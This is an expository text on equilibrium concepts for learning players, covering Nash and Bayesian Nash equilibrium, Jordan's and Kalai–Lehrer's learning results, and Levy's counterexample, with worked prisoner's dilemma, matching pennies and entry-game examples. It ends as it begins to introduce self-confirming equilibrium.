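# Equilibrium Concepts for Players Who Learn About Their Opponents

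## Strategies, beliefs and why learning unsettles equilibrium

Game theory is the mathematical study of situations in which each participant's result depends partly on what the others do. Economists apply it to auctions and price competition, political scientists to voting and deterrence, and biologists to contests between animals. Its central concept is the Nash equilibrium, named after the mathematician John Nash. A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each player, such that no player can do better by changing strategy alone.

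That definition compares each player's strategy with what the other players actually do. Often a player does not know what the others do and has to learn it by playing, usually with a partial view and while the others are learning too. Theorists have developed several equilibrium concepts for such players. Some require a player to be right only about what the player observes. Others do not use beliefs and are based on how much better a player could have done in hindsight. One family treats the learning method itself as the player's choice. All of them share a vocabulary with ordinary game theory, and two very small games are enough to introduce it.

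### Two games

A finite game consists of some players, a finite list of actions for each, and a payoff to each player for every combination of actions. A payoff is a number that measures how much a player values an outcome. A two-player game can be written as a table, called the payoff matrix, where each cell lists the row player's payoff and then the column player's.

In matching pennies, each player lays down a coin. The Matcher wins if the coins show the same face, and the Mismatcher wins if they differ. The winner gets 1 and the loser gets 0.

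| | Mismatcher: Heads | Mismatcher: Tails |
|---|---|---|
| **Matcher: Heads** | 1, 0 | 0, 1 |
| **Matcher: Tails** | 0, 1 | 1, 0 |

A. W. Tucker, Nash's thesis adviser, devised the prisoner's dilemma. According to Kuhn, Harsanyi and colleagues (1994) in *The Work of John Nash in Game Theory*, a shortage of offices at Stanford in the spring of 1950 had put Tucker among the psychologists, and he made up the game for a seminar that one of them requested.

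| | Cooperate | Defect |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Defect** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

A belief, or conjecture, is a player's probability distribution over what the opponents will do, and a best response is a strategy that maximises the player's expected payoff given that belief. In the prisoner's dilemma, defecting is the best response to any belief. It yields 5 instead of 3 against a cooperator and 1 instead of 0 against a defector, so both players defect and get 1 each, although each would get 3 if both cooperated.

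In matching pennies, if the Matcher expects Heads with probability q, showing Heads wins with probability q and showing Tails wins with probability 1 − q, so the best response is Heads if q is above one half and Tails if it is below. No pair of pure strategies, or definite choices, can be an equilibrium, because the losing player would switch. Nash therefore allowed mixed strategies, which are probability distributions over pure strategies. If the Mismatcher showed Heads more than half the time in equilibrium, the Matcher would always show Heads, and the Mismatcher would then do best by never showing Heads, a contradiction. The same argument rules out probabilities below one half, and it applies to the Matcher's probabilities too. In the only equilibrium, both players show Heads half the time and each wins half the time.

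In this equilibrium, each player faces an opponent who plays half and half, so every strategy does equally well and neither player has a reason to prefer those proportions. Kuhn and colleagues describe John Harsanyi's answer, which interprets a player's mixed strategy as the other player's belief about what that player will do. The Matcher may have definite reasons for showing Heads today, while the Mismatcher can predict only that Heads and Tails are equally likely.

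### Equilibrium as a fixed point

*Equilibrium Points in n-Person Games* (Nash, 1950) defines equilibrium in a way that makes its existence almost a matter of geometry. A profile assigns one strategy to each player. One profile "counters" another if each strategy in the first is a best response to the other players' strategies in the second. The best-response map sends each profile to the set of profiles that counter it. An equilibrium is a profile that counters itself, and so is a fixed point of this map.

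Every finite game has at least one Nash equilibrium. The set of mixed profiles is closed, bounded and convex. Each profile has a nonempty set of best responses, which is convex because any mixture of two best responses is also a best response. Because payoffs vary continuously with the probabilities, the map from profiles to their best responses has a closed graph. By Kakutani's theorem, a map with these properties has a fixed point, which here is a profile that is a best response to itself. In matching pennies, the Matcher's best response can be plotted against q, and the Mismatcher's against the Matcher's probability of Heads. The two stepped lines cross once, in the middle of the square.

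A year later, Nash (1951), in *Non-Cooperative Games*, gave a proof that looks more like players adjusting. He adds to each pure strategy's probability the amount by which it would earn more than the player earns now, or zero if it would earn less, and then rescales the probabilities to sum to one. This map is continuous, so by Brouwer's fixed-point theorem it leaves some profile unchanged. That profile must be an equilibrium. Among the pure strategies a player uses, at least one earns no more than the player's average and so receives no addition. If any other strategy received one, rescaling would reduce the first strategy's probability, and the profile would change. For example, if both players in matching pennies show Heads for certain, the Mismatcher would gain 1 by switching to Tails, so one step of the map has the Mismatcher play Heads and Tails with equal probability.

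The map can cycle when run as an adjustment process, as Biggar, Papadimitriou and Piliouras (2026) point out in *On the Complexity of Learning Nash Equilibria*, so it is not a theory of learning that always succeeds. Whether any reasonable process must reach an equilibrium is a separate and harder question than whether an equilibrium exists.

Learners usually get close to an equilibrium without reaching it, so theorists also use a looser notion, the ε-Nash equilibrium. This is a strategy profile in which no player can gain more than ε by changing strategy alone. If the Matcher shows Heads 55 times in 100 and the Mismatcher shows each side half the time, the Mismatcher could win 0.55 instead of 0.5 by always showing Tails, and the pair of strategies is a 0.05-Nash equilibrium.

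### Games with an order of moves, and games that repeat

A table does not show the order of moves or what each player sees. To show these, theorists draw the game as a tree, called its extensive form, with a branch for every action. An information set is a group of points in the tree that the player about to move cannot tell apart. Suppose the Matcher lays the coin down first, face up. The Mismatcher then has two information sets, one for each face, and wins every time. If the Matcher covers the coin, the two points form a single information set and the game is ordinary matching pennies.

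A strategy in such a game names an action, or probabilities of actions, at each of the player's information sets. Nash did this for a three-player poker game with only high and low cards, using "behavior parameters", his term for the probability of each action in each situation. In the game's only equilibrium, the second player bluffs by opening the betting on a low card with probability 0.044. The path of play consists of the moves and situations that occur with positive probability when the players follow their strategies. A strategy also specifies what the player would do in situations off that path, but nobody observes those choices.

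Strategies are larger still in a repeated game, where the same players play one game, the stage game, round after round. A strategy is then a rule that turns the history so far into an action or a mixture of actions. In a three-round prisoner's dilemma, a pure strategy must specify an action for each of 21 possible histories, so each player has more than two million pure strategies. For this reason, Shoham, Powers and Grenager (2006) doubt in *If multi-agent learning is the answer, what is the question?* that players consider every strategy available to themselves or to others.

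In a game with no last round, payoffs are usually discounted: a payoff t rounds ahead is multiplied by δ to the power t, where δ is a number between 0 and 1. Suppose both players in the repeated prisoner's dilemma cooperate until someone defects, and defect ever after. A player who keeps to this strategy gets 3 in every round, worth 3/(1 − δ) in total. A player who defects at once gets 5 now and 1 in every later round, worth 5 + δ/(1 − δ). Cooperating is at least as good as defecting whenever δ is at least one half, so mutual cooperation is then an equilibrium path, though it is not an equilibrium in a single round.

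The repeated game also shows that play in an ε-Nash equilibrium can be very different from play in any exact equilibrium, even when ε is small. Suppose there are exactly 100 rounds and players care about their average payoff. If both use the same strategy as before, the most either can gain is 2 points, by defecting in the final round, which raises the average by 0.02. The pair is therefore a 0.02-Nash equilibrium in which the players cooperate in every round, but in every exact Nash equilibrium of this game they defect in every round.

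### Nash's two reasons to expect equilibrium

Nash's 1950 doctoral thesis gives two reasons why players would play an equilibrium. According to Kuhn and colleagues, he gave them in no other publication.

One answer relies on the players' reasoning. Suppose a game has a unique rational prediction, the players can deduce it, and knowing it gives none of them a reason to act otherwise. The prediction must then be a Nash equilibrium, because under any other prediction at least one player would have a reason to deviate. Nash called this "quite strongly a rationalistic and idealizing interpretation", and uniqueness is a strong requirement. In one of his own examples, the row player chooses a or b and the column player chooses α or β. Both (a, α), with payoffs 1, 2, and (b, β), with payoffs 2, 1, are equilibria. If the row player expects the second and the column player expects the first, they play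 (b, α) and get −4 and −1. Each has chosen a best response to their belief, but the beliefs are inconsistent with each other. Fudenberg and Levine (2009) make the general point in *Learning and Equilibrium* that common knowledge of rationality does not by itself align players' expectations.

Nash's other answer, the "mass action" interpretation, requires much less of the players. Each position in the game has a large population, from which participants are drawn at random to play. They need not know the game's structure or reason about it, only gather experience of how well each pure strategy does. If the frequencies of the strategies are stable, people learn which ones have the highest payoffs and use only those, and the frequencies then form a Nash equilibrium. In matching pennies, for example, no Matcher has to toss a coin if half of them always show Heads and the other half always show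 Tails.

This is a theory of learning, and I think it is fair to say of it that the word "stable" carries most of the weight. <br>

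## Uncertainty about opponents' types: Bayesian Nash equilibrium

Players who reason their way to a Nash equilibrium must know the payoffs, and real players often do not. A firm setting a price rarely knows its rival's costs, and a bidder rarely knows what the object is worth to the other bidders. Game theorists call these games of incomplete information. Harsanyi (1967), in *Games with Incomplete Information Played by "Bayesian" Players, I-III*, blamed the slow progress of the theory of such games on an infinite regress.

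Suppose two firms compete on price and neither knows the other's costs. Firm 1's best price depends on what it expects firm 2's costs to be. It also depends on what firm 1 thinks firm 2 expects firm 1's costs to be, because that expectation affects firm 2's price. These expectations about expectations continue without end, and a model that includes all of them needs probability distributions over probability distributions. Harsanyi accepted that mathematicians could define such distributions, but he thought the resulting models were far too cumbersome to use.

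### Types and the common prior

Harsanyi's solution was to represent everything a player privately knows as the player's type. A firm's type covers its costs, its finances and its information about the rival. At the start of the game, chance picks a type for each player from a probability distribution that all the players know, now called the common prior. Each player sees only their own type, and then everyone chooses an action. The players know the rules of this new game but not each other's types, like poker players who cannot see each other's cards. Game theorists already had methods for analyzing games of this kind.

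Suppose each of two firms has either high or low costs. The common prior gives probability 0.4 to both firms having low costs, 0.4 to both having high costs, and 0.1 to each of the two mixed cases. A low-cost firm then believes that its rival has low costs with probability 0.4/0.5 = 0.8. A low-cost rival would give probability 0.8 to the first firm having low costs, while a high-cost rival would give it only 0.2. The first firm therefore believes with probability 0.8 that its rival's belief is 0.8, and with probability 0.2 that it is 0.2. The four probabilities in the prior determine all further beliefs about beliefs in the same way.

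Harsanyi does not require players to believe that such a lottery took place, only that each player's probabilities about the others match the conditional probabilities that the common prior implies, given the player's own type. A player who maximises expected payoff then faces the same decision in the lottery game as in the original situation. Other kinds of ignorance can be treated as ignorance about payoffs. For example, an army that does not know whether the enemy has a certain weapon can assume that the enemy has it but may get too low a payoff from it ever to use it.

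Some sets of beliefs are not consistent with any common prior. In Part III (1968) of the same work, Harsanyi shows that when a common prior exists, it is essentially unique, and he recommends using one unless there is a special reason not to. Kojevnikov and Song (2025), in *Existence of Bayesian Equilibria in Incomplete Information Games without Common Priors*, cite critics who find the common prior assumption neither plausible nor meaningful as a description of what players believe.

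### The equilibrium and an entry game

A strategy in the lottery game is a rule that gives an action, or a mixture of actions, for each type the player might have. Consider a player of type t who faces one opponent. Write p(s | t) for the probability that the opponent's type is s, σ(b | s) for the probability that the opponent's rule gives to action b at type s, and u for the player's payoff. The expected payoff of action a is

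Σₛ Σ_b p(s | t) · σ(b | s) · u(a, b, t, s).

The player averages their payoff over the opponent's possible types and what each type would do. A Bayesian Nash equilibrium is a profile of rules, one for each player, in which every type of every player uses only actions that maximise this average. In Part II, Harsanyi proves that these profiles are the Nash equilibria of the lottery game. This is because a player's payoff before the lottery is a weighted average of the payoffs of their types, so a rule is best overall exactly when it is best for each type that can occur.

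Suppose a firm is deciding whether to enter a market that has one incumbent. The incumbent is tough with probability q and soft otherwise. If the firm enters, a tough incumbent does better by fighting a price war, and a soft one does better by accommodating. The firm's payoff is −1 if it enters and the incumbent fights, 1 if it enters and the incumbent accommodates, and 0 if it stays out. Its expected payoff from entering is therefore (1 − q) − q = 1 − 2q, so entering is optimal when q is at most one half. If q is 0.3, the firm enters and expects a payoff of 0.4. Entering is the best choice given what the firm knows, even though it leads to a price war 30% of the time.

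For every value of q, this game has a second Bayesian Nash equilibrium, in which both types of incumbent plan to fight and the newcomer stays out. The soft incumbent loses nothing by planning to fight because the newcomer never enters. Game theorists usually discard equilibria that depend on such empty threats, but the definition above allows them.

### When an equilibrium exists

Reinhard Selten suggested to Harsanyi that each type could be treated as a separate player. The entry game then has three players: the newcomer, the tough incumbent and the soft incumbent. If there are finitely many players, actions and types, the enlarged game is also finite, so by Nash's theorem it has an equilibrium.

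Economists often prefer a continuum of types because costs, valuations and prices are easier to handle as continuous quantities, but the guarantee then fails. *Games of incomplete information, ergodic theory, and the measurability of equilibria* (Simon, 2003) constructs a counterexample with three players and two moves each, a variant of matching pennies in which Player One wants a mismatch with the other two. A state of the world is a sequence of fair coin tosses, endless in both directions, and the toss at position zero determines the payoffs. Player One cannot tell a sequence from its reflection about position zero, and Players Two and Three cannot tell a sequence from its reflection about the midpoint between positions zero and one. One reflection followed by the other shifts the sequence by one place, so the optimal move in one state depends on behaviour in the next, along an endless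 chain.

Simon encodes the way Players Two and Three mix their moves as a real number. In equilibrium, the numbers at successive states on the chain must add up to 1 or −1, depending on a toss. Over two steps the number therefore rises by 2, falls by 2 or stays the same, which makes it a random walk. On almost every chain, it lies beyond any given bound at at least half of the states. Under a measurable rule, roughly one regular enough to have an average payoff, the number would have to stay within some fixed range at nine states in ten, which contradicts this. Simon rules out equilibria without mixing by a separate argument, so the game has no measurable equilibrium.

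Simon's game does have many equilibria that are not measurable. Each chain has only countably many states and so has an equilibrium of its own, and the axiom of choice allows us to select one for every chain at once. These equilibria are of little use to economists, because nobody can construct the strategies explicitly and their average payoffs are undefined. The game also has measurable approximate equilibria, in which no type can gain more than a small amount by deviating. Hellman (2014), in *A game with no Bayesian approximate equilibria*, constructed a two-player game that has no measurable approximate equilibrium once the permitted gain is small enough.

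These examples need very large type sets. Kojevnikov and Song prove that a wide class of games with finitely or countably many types has a Bayesian equilibrium, even without a common prior. With uncountably many types, an equilibrium still exists if a single distribution, under which the players' types are independent, gives positive probability to every event that any type of any player thinks possible. This condition fails when two players see the same continuously varying signal. It also fails in Simon's game, where each player considers at most two of the uncountably many states possible.

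### What learners would have to observe

In the entry game, the newcomer does not know which type of incumbent it faces, but it knows that tough incumbents fight, that soft ones accommodate, and how common each type is. A Bayesian Nash equilibrium with a common prior assumes that players know how every type behaves and how common it is.

Players might get this knowledge from experience. Dekel, Fudenberg and Levine (2002), in *Learning to Play Bayesian Games*, examine what players would have to observe to do so. In their main model, players repeat the same game, and chance draws new types each round from a fixed true distribution. Players know their own payoff functions but not the distribution or the others' rules. After each round they receive a signal, which may reveal a great deal or nothing.

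Dekel and colleagues study the steady states of learning without modeling the learning itself. A steady state is a situation that persists when players keep learning from the signals they observe. In a steady state, each player best responds to a belief about types and a conjecture about the others' rules, which together correctly predict how often each signal occurs. How close these steady states come to Bayesian Nash equilibrium depends on which signals players observe.

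| What players observe after each round | The steady states |
|---|---|
| All actions and all types | The Bayesian Nash equilibria with the true distribution as common prior |
| Their own payoffs, when every combination of actions and types gives a different payoff | The same |
| The others' actions, when payoffs do not depend on the others' types | The same strategies, though players may be wrong about types |
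| The others' actions, when payoffs do depend on the others' types | Possibly profiles that are not equilibria under any common prior |
| Nothing | Every profile of undominated strategies |

The entry game belongs in the third row. The newcomer cares how often incumbents fight, not which ones do, so it only needs to see their actions. But these must include what the incumbent would have done in rounds when the newcomer stays out. A newcomer that sees only the results of its own entries may stay out forever because of a false belief.

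For the fourth row, Dekel and colleagues give an example in which the row player's type is +1 with probability 2/3 and −1 with probability 1/3. Each player chooses +1 or −1. The row player's payoff is type times action, so they always match action to type. The column player's payoff is the row player's type times both actions, so the column player should always choose +1, which would earn 1. Suppose the column player knows the probabilities of the types and sees every action, but thinks that type −1 chooses +1 and that type +1 tosses a coin. This conjecture predicts that the row player chooses +1 in 1/3 + 1/3 = 2/3 of rounds, which is what happens. It also implies that the product of type and action averages −1/3, so the column player chooses −1 and loses 1 every round. The observed actions never contradict the conjecture, although a look at the payoffs would.

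### Equilibrium without a common prior

Some economists use Bayesian Nash equilibrium without assuming a common prior, so players know one another's strategies but may disagree about how likely each type is. Dekel and colleagues argue that learning rarely leads to this outcome, because players whose signals are rich enough to learn the strategies tend to learn the distribution of types as well.

In their example, chance picks L or R with equal probability, and a column player who sees the result plays l after L and r after R. Two row players do not see it. Each can choose U, which yields 3/4 for certain, or D, which yields 1 to the first row player if the column player chooses l, 1 to the second if the column player chooses r, and 0 otherwise. The first row player believes that L has probability 0.9, and the second believes the same of R. Both know the column player's rule, so in equilibrium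 both choose D and expect 0.9. If the game recurs and they see the column player's actions, they learn that l and r each occur half the time. D then yields only 1/2 on average, so both switch to U. If they see nothing, both may keep choosing D, but their beliefs are then so loosely constrained that either could just as well choose U.

One exception is when players observe actions but not payoffs and have correct beliefs about the distribution of one another's types. The steady states are then the same as the equilibria, even if the players disagree about some other fact that none of them observes. Dekel and colleagues mention a model by David Spector in which players observe actions but not payoffs, and Spector noted that players who saw their payoffs would learn the truth. Such assumptions may suit particular applications, but they need to be justified in each one.

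Dekel and colleagues accept that some situations are better modelled without a common prior, but they doubt that Nash equilibrium is appropriate there. Players who tried to reach equilibrium by reasoning alone would again face the problem of several equilibria, and the calculation may need more information than they have. I find the argument persuasive as far as learning goes, since it would be odd if a player could discover an opponent's whole rule but not how often the opponent's types occur.

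### Learning payoffs while playing an equilibrium

If chance draws the types only once, players need to learn only the types they actually face. Dekel and colleagues show that the steady states are then the Nash equilibria of the game with the real payoffs, provided that payoffs do not depend on the others' types and players observe actions. Jordan (1991), in *Bayesian learning in normal form games*, had already described a process that leads to such equilibria.

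In Jordan's model, chance draws every player's payoff function once, from a common prior under which the players' payoffs are independent. Each player knows only their own payoff function. In every round, the players play a Bayesian Nash equilibrium of the one-round game given their current beliefs, see what the others chose, and update their beliefs by Bayes' rule. The players are myopic: each maximises the current round's payoff and ignores how their choice affects what the others learn.

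Jordan proves that, with probability one, the forecast of play given everything observed so far converges to the set of Nash equilibria of the true game. If the prior is spread evenly enough over the possible payoffs, this holds for every game, not just for almost every draw of payoffs. The forecast need not settle on a single equilibrium, because a game may have several and play may keep moving among them. Players also need not randomize. In matching pennies, for example, they can choose a definite action in every round while the forecast approaches equal odds on heads and tails, which fits Harsanyi's interpretation of a mixed strategy as a belief.

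Suppose the newcomer plays the entry game repeatedly against the same incumbent, which is tough with probability 0.4. The newcomer enters in the first round, and the incumbent's response reveals its type. After that, the newcomer enters every round against a soft incumbent and never against a tough one, as in the equilibrium with known payoffs.

Myopia matters here because a soft incumbent that looked ahead might fight the first entry to seem tough, and the newcomer could then learn much less from a price war. Jordan's players also start with a great deal of knowledge, since they share a correct prior and know in every round how each possible type of opponent will play. In *Learning in Bayesian Games by Bounded Rational Players I*, Kim and Yannelis let players choose approximate best responses and be completely irrational in some states of the world, yet through repetition the players can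 still reach an equilibrium outcome that reflects full information. But these players begin close to equilibrium and learn about payoffs, which leaves open how players come to know one another's rules. Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer instead assume far-sighted players who best respond to their own beliefs about the whole repeated game, and their result extends to opponents with unknown payoffs.

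## Bayesian players who learn to predict each other: the Kalai–Lehrer theorem

In *Rational Learning Leads to Nash Equilibrium*, Kalai and Lehrer (1993) let each player begin with private beliefs about how the others will play. They prove that play eventually comes close to a Nash equilibrium of the repeated game, provided that no player's beliefs rule out what actually happens. This is a strong argument that rational learning leads to Nash equilibrium, because the players need not know one another's payoffs, share a prior or believe that the others are rational.

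### The model

A finite number of players repeat a finite stage game infinitely many times. Each player knows their own payoffs, discounts future payoffs and sees every action the others take. Before the first round, each player has a belief about the strategies the others will use in the whole repeated game, and chooses a best response to that belief. Players update their beliefs by Bayes' rule as they observe play. Unlike Jordan's myopic players, they consider how the others will react to each move.

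A belief may cover many strategies, but it is equivalent to a single forecast of the probability of each action after every possible history. With three or more players, the forecast must treat the opponents as choosing independently. The forecast and the player's own strategy together determine a probability for every event in the course of play, such as "nobody ever defects". The players' actual strategies also determine a probability for each event.

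Kalai and Lehrer assume absolute continuity, which means that any event with positive probability under the real strategies must have positive probability under each player's forecast. This holds if each player's prior contains a grain of truth, meaning it gives positive probability, however small, to the strategies the opponents really use.

### A prisoner's dilemma with an unknown end

Kalai and Lehrer's example is a repeated prisoner's dilemma, which *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2024) also works through. Let g_t be the strategy that cooperates before round t as long as nobody has defected, and otherwise defects. The strategy g_∞ never defects first. Each player believes that the other uses one of these strategies, but does not know which.

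Suppose the payoffs are those used earlier (3 each for mutual cooperation, 1 each for mutual defection, and 5 and 0 when one player defects alone) and the discount factor is 0.9. The row player assigns probability 0.2 to g_∞, 0.4 to g_1, 0.2 to g_2, 0.1 to g_3, and half as much to each later strategy as to the one before. One round of mutual cooperation rules out g_1, so Bayes' rule divides the other probabilities by 0.6, raising that of g_∞ from 0.2 to 0.33. Each further round of mutual cooperation raises it again.

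| Round, if both have cooperated so far | Probability that the opponent defects now | Probability of g_∞ | Value of cooperating until the opponent defects | Value of defecting now |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 14.7 | 12.4 |
| 2 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 17.3 | 12.7 |
| 3 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 20.5 | 13.0 |
| 4 | 0.17 | 0.67 | 23.6 | 13.3 |
| 5 | 0.10 | 0.80 | 26.2 | 13.6 |

A player who defects gets 5 or 1 in the current round, depending on what the opponent does, and 1 in every later round. Those later rounds are worth 9 in total. Cooperating is worth 30 if the opponent plays g_∞, and as little as 9 if the opponent defects at once. Given these beliefs, cooperating is better in every round, so the row player's best response is g_∞.

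Suppose the column player is almost sure of an early defection, giving probability 0.9 to g_4 and dividing the other 0.1 in the row player's proportions, so that g_∞ gets 0.02. If both have cooperated for three rounds, the column player expects a defection in round 4 with probability 0.97, so it is better to defect first. In round 3, defecting is worth 14.0 and waiting another round is worth 12.1. In round 2, defecting is worth 13.9 and waiting is worth 15.4, so the best response is g_3.

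For any prior over these strategies, the best response is also one of them. Under every strategy the player thinks possible, the opponent responds to a defection by defecting forever, so the player's only choice is when to defect first if the opponent has not already defected. Each possible choice corresponds to some g_t.

When these two players meet, they cooperate for two rounds, the column player defects in the third, and both defect from then on. The row player's prior assigned probability 0.1 to g_3 and the column player's assigned 0.02 to g_∞, so both priors contained a grain of truth. From round 4 both players forecast correctly, and permanent defection is a Nash equilibrium of the repeated game. If both players had the row player's prior, they would cooperate forever, which is also the path of a Nash equilibrium.

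### From accurate forecasts to equilibrium

The proof begins with a theorem that David Blackwell and Lester Dubins published in 1962. If a forecast satisfies absolute continuity, then with probability one the updated forecast and the true probabilities converge for all future events at once, including events that depend on the infinite future. *Merging and testing opinions* (2014) explains that the theorem can be interpreted as showing that observers with compatible opinions come to agree, or that a Bayesian learner's predictions become accurate. Kalai and Lehrer's proof uses the second interpretation.

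QuantEcon's *Merging of Opinions*, an online lecture, proves the theorem with a likelihood ratio, the probability of the history so far under the real process divided by its probability under the forecast. Absolute continuity guarantees that the ratio approaches a positive, finite limit on almost every path of the real process. Once the ratio has nearly stopped changing, the real process and the forecast must give nearly the same probabilities to whatever comes next. If the row player faces g_∞, the ratio rises from 1 to 1.67, 2.5, 3.33 and 4, towards a limit of 5. After ten rounds of cooperation, the row player's forecast of any future event is wrong by less than 0.004.

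The ratio can also grow without limit. Suppose both players leave g_∞ out of their priors and think that, if nobody has defected yet, the other will defect with probability 0.1 in each round. Cooperating is worth 18.9 and defecting 13.6, so both cooperate forever. Their priors gave positive probability to every finite run of cooperation but zero to an endless one. After n rounds the ratio is 1/0.9ⁿ, and both players still expect a defection with probability 0.1 in the next round. They follow an equilibrium path anyway, so absolute continuity is not necessary for equilibrium play, though it is close to necessary for merging. Kalai and Lehrer proved in 1994 that if a forecast gives positive probability to every finite history that can occur and merges with the real process, absolute continuity must have held. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) restates this result.

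A strategy that is a best response to a player's prior remains a best response to the updated belief after any history the player thought possible, since otherwise the player could have planned a better strategy from the start. So late in the game, each player best responds to almost correct beliefs about the course of play. Kalai and Lehrer call this a subjective equilibrium. The players' beliefs about what would follow a deviation may still be badly wrong, because nobody deviates and finds out.

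For example, suppose the column player is certain of facing g_∞ and cooperates unconditionally, which is a best response to g_∞. The row player, with the same prior as before, cooperates for fear of being punished, although the column player would never punish a defection. Both forecast play correctly in the long run, and absolute continuity holds even though the row player's prior gives no weight to unconditional cooperation. But the strategies are not a Nash equilibrium, because the row player could defect in every round and get a total of 50 instead of 30.

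In the last step, Kalai and Lehrer replace what the opponents would do after a player's deviation with what that player believes they would do. Play stays the same because nobody deviates, and each player's strategy is now a best response to the others' strategies as well as to a belief about them. In the example, g_∞ replaces unconditional cooperation, and two players who both use g_∞ are in Nash equilibrium. The theorem requires observed actions because the opponents can react to a deviation only if they see it. It requires independent beliefs because players in a Nash equilibrium randomise separately, so no strategies could reproduce a belief that two opponents would secretly coordinate their punishment. Without these conditions this construction can fail, and the natural concept is then self-confirming equilibrium.

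The result is approximate because the players' forecasts become only nearly right. For every ε above zero, with probability one, from some round on the probabilities of all future events are within ε of those in some ε-Nash equilibrium of the repeated game. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) applies the same two stages, subjective equilibrium and then ε-Nash equilibrium, to artificial Bayesian agents. *Reasonably reasoning AI agents can avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably* (2026) adapts the argument to language models. It proves that, under mild conditions, agents reach Nash play along the path they actually follow if they update their beliefs about opponents' strategies by Bayes' rule and learn to best respond in the long run.

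Wyeth and colleagues find it impressive that the players need no forced exploration. Bayesian learners often fail to learn because they wrongly believe an action is dangerous and never try it. Such an error does not affect the conclusion of Kalai and Lehrer's theorem, because an equilibrium can include the threat that the player imagines. However, the theorem concerns only the path of play, and the players' actual strategies may never form an equilibrium.

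The absolute continuity condition on priors can be demanding, as matching pennies shows. In the only equilibrium of the repeated game, both players choose Heads with probability one half in every round. A Bayesian player never needs to randomise, since some definite action is always a best response. But if both players never randomised and their beliefs satisfied absolute continuity, each would learn to predict the other and win almost every round. This is impossible, because one player loses whenever the other wins. So players who meet the condition must randomise. Theorists have proved several impossibility results about whether reasonable priors can meet the condition in games like this.

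### Opponents with unknown payoffs

The theorem has a corollary for games in which players do not know one another's payoffs. Suppose chance draws the players' types once, independently, from finite or countable sets, each player's payoffs depend only on that player's own type, and the players follow a Bayesian Nash equilibrium of the whole repeated game. Each player then knows what strategy every type of opponent would follow and gives positive probability to every type that can occur, so absolute continuity holds without further assumptions. Kalai and Lehrer conclude that play eventually comes close to an ε-Nash equilibrium of the game with the real payoffs.

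The players may never learn what those payoffs are. If the entry game is repeated and the newcomer always stays out because both types of incumbent plan to fight, it never discovers whether the incumbent is soft. But the newcomer also always stays out in one Nash equilibrium of the repeated game against an incumbent known to be soft, so its ignorance need not change how the game is played.

This conclusion can fail when types vary continuously. *Belief Learning*, an encyclopedia article, explains the difficulty with matching pennies. As in Jordan's model, the players choose definite actions while their forecasts approach equal odds. Each player keeps learning about the other's type but never learns enough to predict the next action, because every single type has probability zero. Their actual strategies therefore never approach the equilibrium, in which each player mixes the two actions equally.

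### Which equilibrium, and when

In the prisoner's dilemma above, changing one player's prior replaced permanent cooperation with permanent defection. The theorem allows both outcomes and many others. With a discount factor of 0.9, two players can also take turns defecting in equilibrium, for an average of 2.5 each per round, if both threaten to defect forever when someone breaks the pattern. Patient players generally have a very large set of equilibrium paths. The theorem is not much more precise for impatient players, because if they care only about the current round, any sequence of stage-game equilibria is an equilibrium path. Play may also keep moving among several equilibria, as in Jordan's model. The theorem is therefore a weak prediction of behaviour in many repeated games, and most of what happens depends on the players' initial beliefs.

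The theorem also does not limit how long learning takes. A grain of truth limits how often a player can be badly surprised, but not when. If the prior gives the opponent's real strategy a probability of one in a million, the likelihood ratio can never exceed a million. When the opponent does not randomise, each round in which the player gave the actual action a probability of one half or less at least doubles the ratio, so there can be at most 19 such rounds. These rounds can come at any time. For example, a row player who faces g_1000 grows more confident of permanent cooperation for 999 rounds and is wrong in round 1000.

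Forecasts of the distant future can improve slowly even in less dramatic cases. QuantEcon simulates a coin that lands heads with probability 0.65. Two observers start with different priors, one expecting heads 11% of the time and the other 89%. After 600 tosses, their forecasts for the next toss differ by only about 0.01, but they still assign probabilities 0.23 apart to some events that depend on the whole remaining sequence. By QuantEcon's approximation, the 0.23 gap would take more than 300,000 tosses to fall to 0.01.

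### Levy's counterexample

Kalai and Lehrer left open whether play must approach the *exact* equilibria of the repeated game. Levy (2015), in *Limits to Rational Learning*, proved that it need not, using a game in which a tiny error about one player leads to a much larger change in the behaviour of four others.

The game has six players, A1 to A4, C and D, who each choose L or R. C and D want to coordinate: they get 2 each if both choose L, 1 each if both choose R, and 0 otherwise. The A players always get 0 from R. If D chooses L, they get 2 from L, so everyone does best when all six choose L. If D chooses R, an A player's expected payoff from L is

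(probability that C chooses L) − (product of the other three A players' tilts),

where a player's tilt is the amount by which their probability of choosing L exceeds one half.

In most rounds all six players choose L. In special rounds, which become rarer, C and D both choose R. The other players wrongly believe that C will choose L in such a round with a small probability x³. If every A player chooses L with probability one half plus x, each expects x³ − x³ = 0 from L, the same as from R, so this is a best response. With x = 0.1, the four A players can choose L 60% of the time because they wrongly believe there is a one in a thousand chance that C will choose L. If they knew that C would choose R, each would expect a loss from L and switch to R.

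Levy makes x shrink from one special round to the next, roughly like 1/√n. The errors about C are of size x³, so their sum is finite and every player's beliefs contain a grain of truth. The tilts are of size x, so the sum of their squares is infinite. By a theorem of Kakutani, someone who watched the infinite sequence of special rounds could therefore distinguish it with certainty from play without such tilts.

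Levy places long runs of L between the special rounds so that later rewards or punishments cannot make the tilts worthwhile. No player wants to spoil such a run, and discounting makes payoffs after it negligible. In an exact equilibrium that resembled the actual play, the players would therefore have to choose almost as if each special round were the only one, and the four A players could not all keep tilts of that size. So for every exact equilibrium, some event is certain under the real strategies but has probability zero under the equilibrium, however long the players have been learning.

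Levy also derives the false belief from an ordinary Bayesian game. C has two equally likely types. One has the payoffs above, and the other is indifferent between all outcomes and sometimes chooses L in a special round. As long as C keeps choosing R, the other players cannot rule out the indifferent type. If C is the type with the payoffs above, play is the same as before. So the corollary about unknown payoffs does not guarantee exact equilibrium either.

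This matters little for most purposes, because Kalai and Lehrer had already proved that play over any fixed number of coming rounds approaches that of an exact equilibrium. In Levy's game the tilts shrink to zero, so an observer who looks only a limited number of rounds ahead would eventually see almost no departure from equilibrium. The example also depends on payoffs that cancel exactly, and Levy leaves open whether anything similar can happen in two-player games or in games with typical payoffs.

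## Beliefs that are right only where play goes: self-confirming equilibrium

Kalai and Lehrer's players reach the path of a Nash equilibrium despite their false fears, because some strategies of their opponents would have made those fears true. But in some games, no strategies would fit everything the players imagine. Self-confirming equilibrium is the standard concept for these cases.

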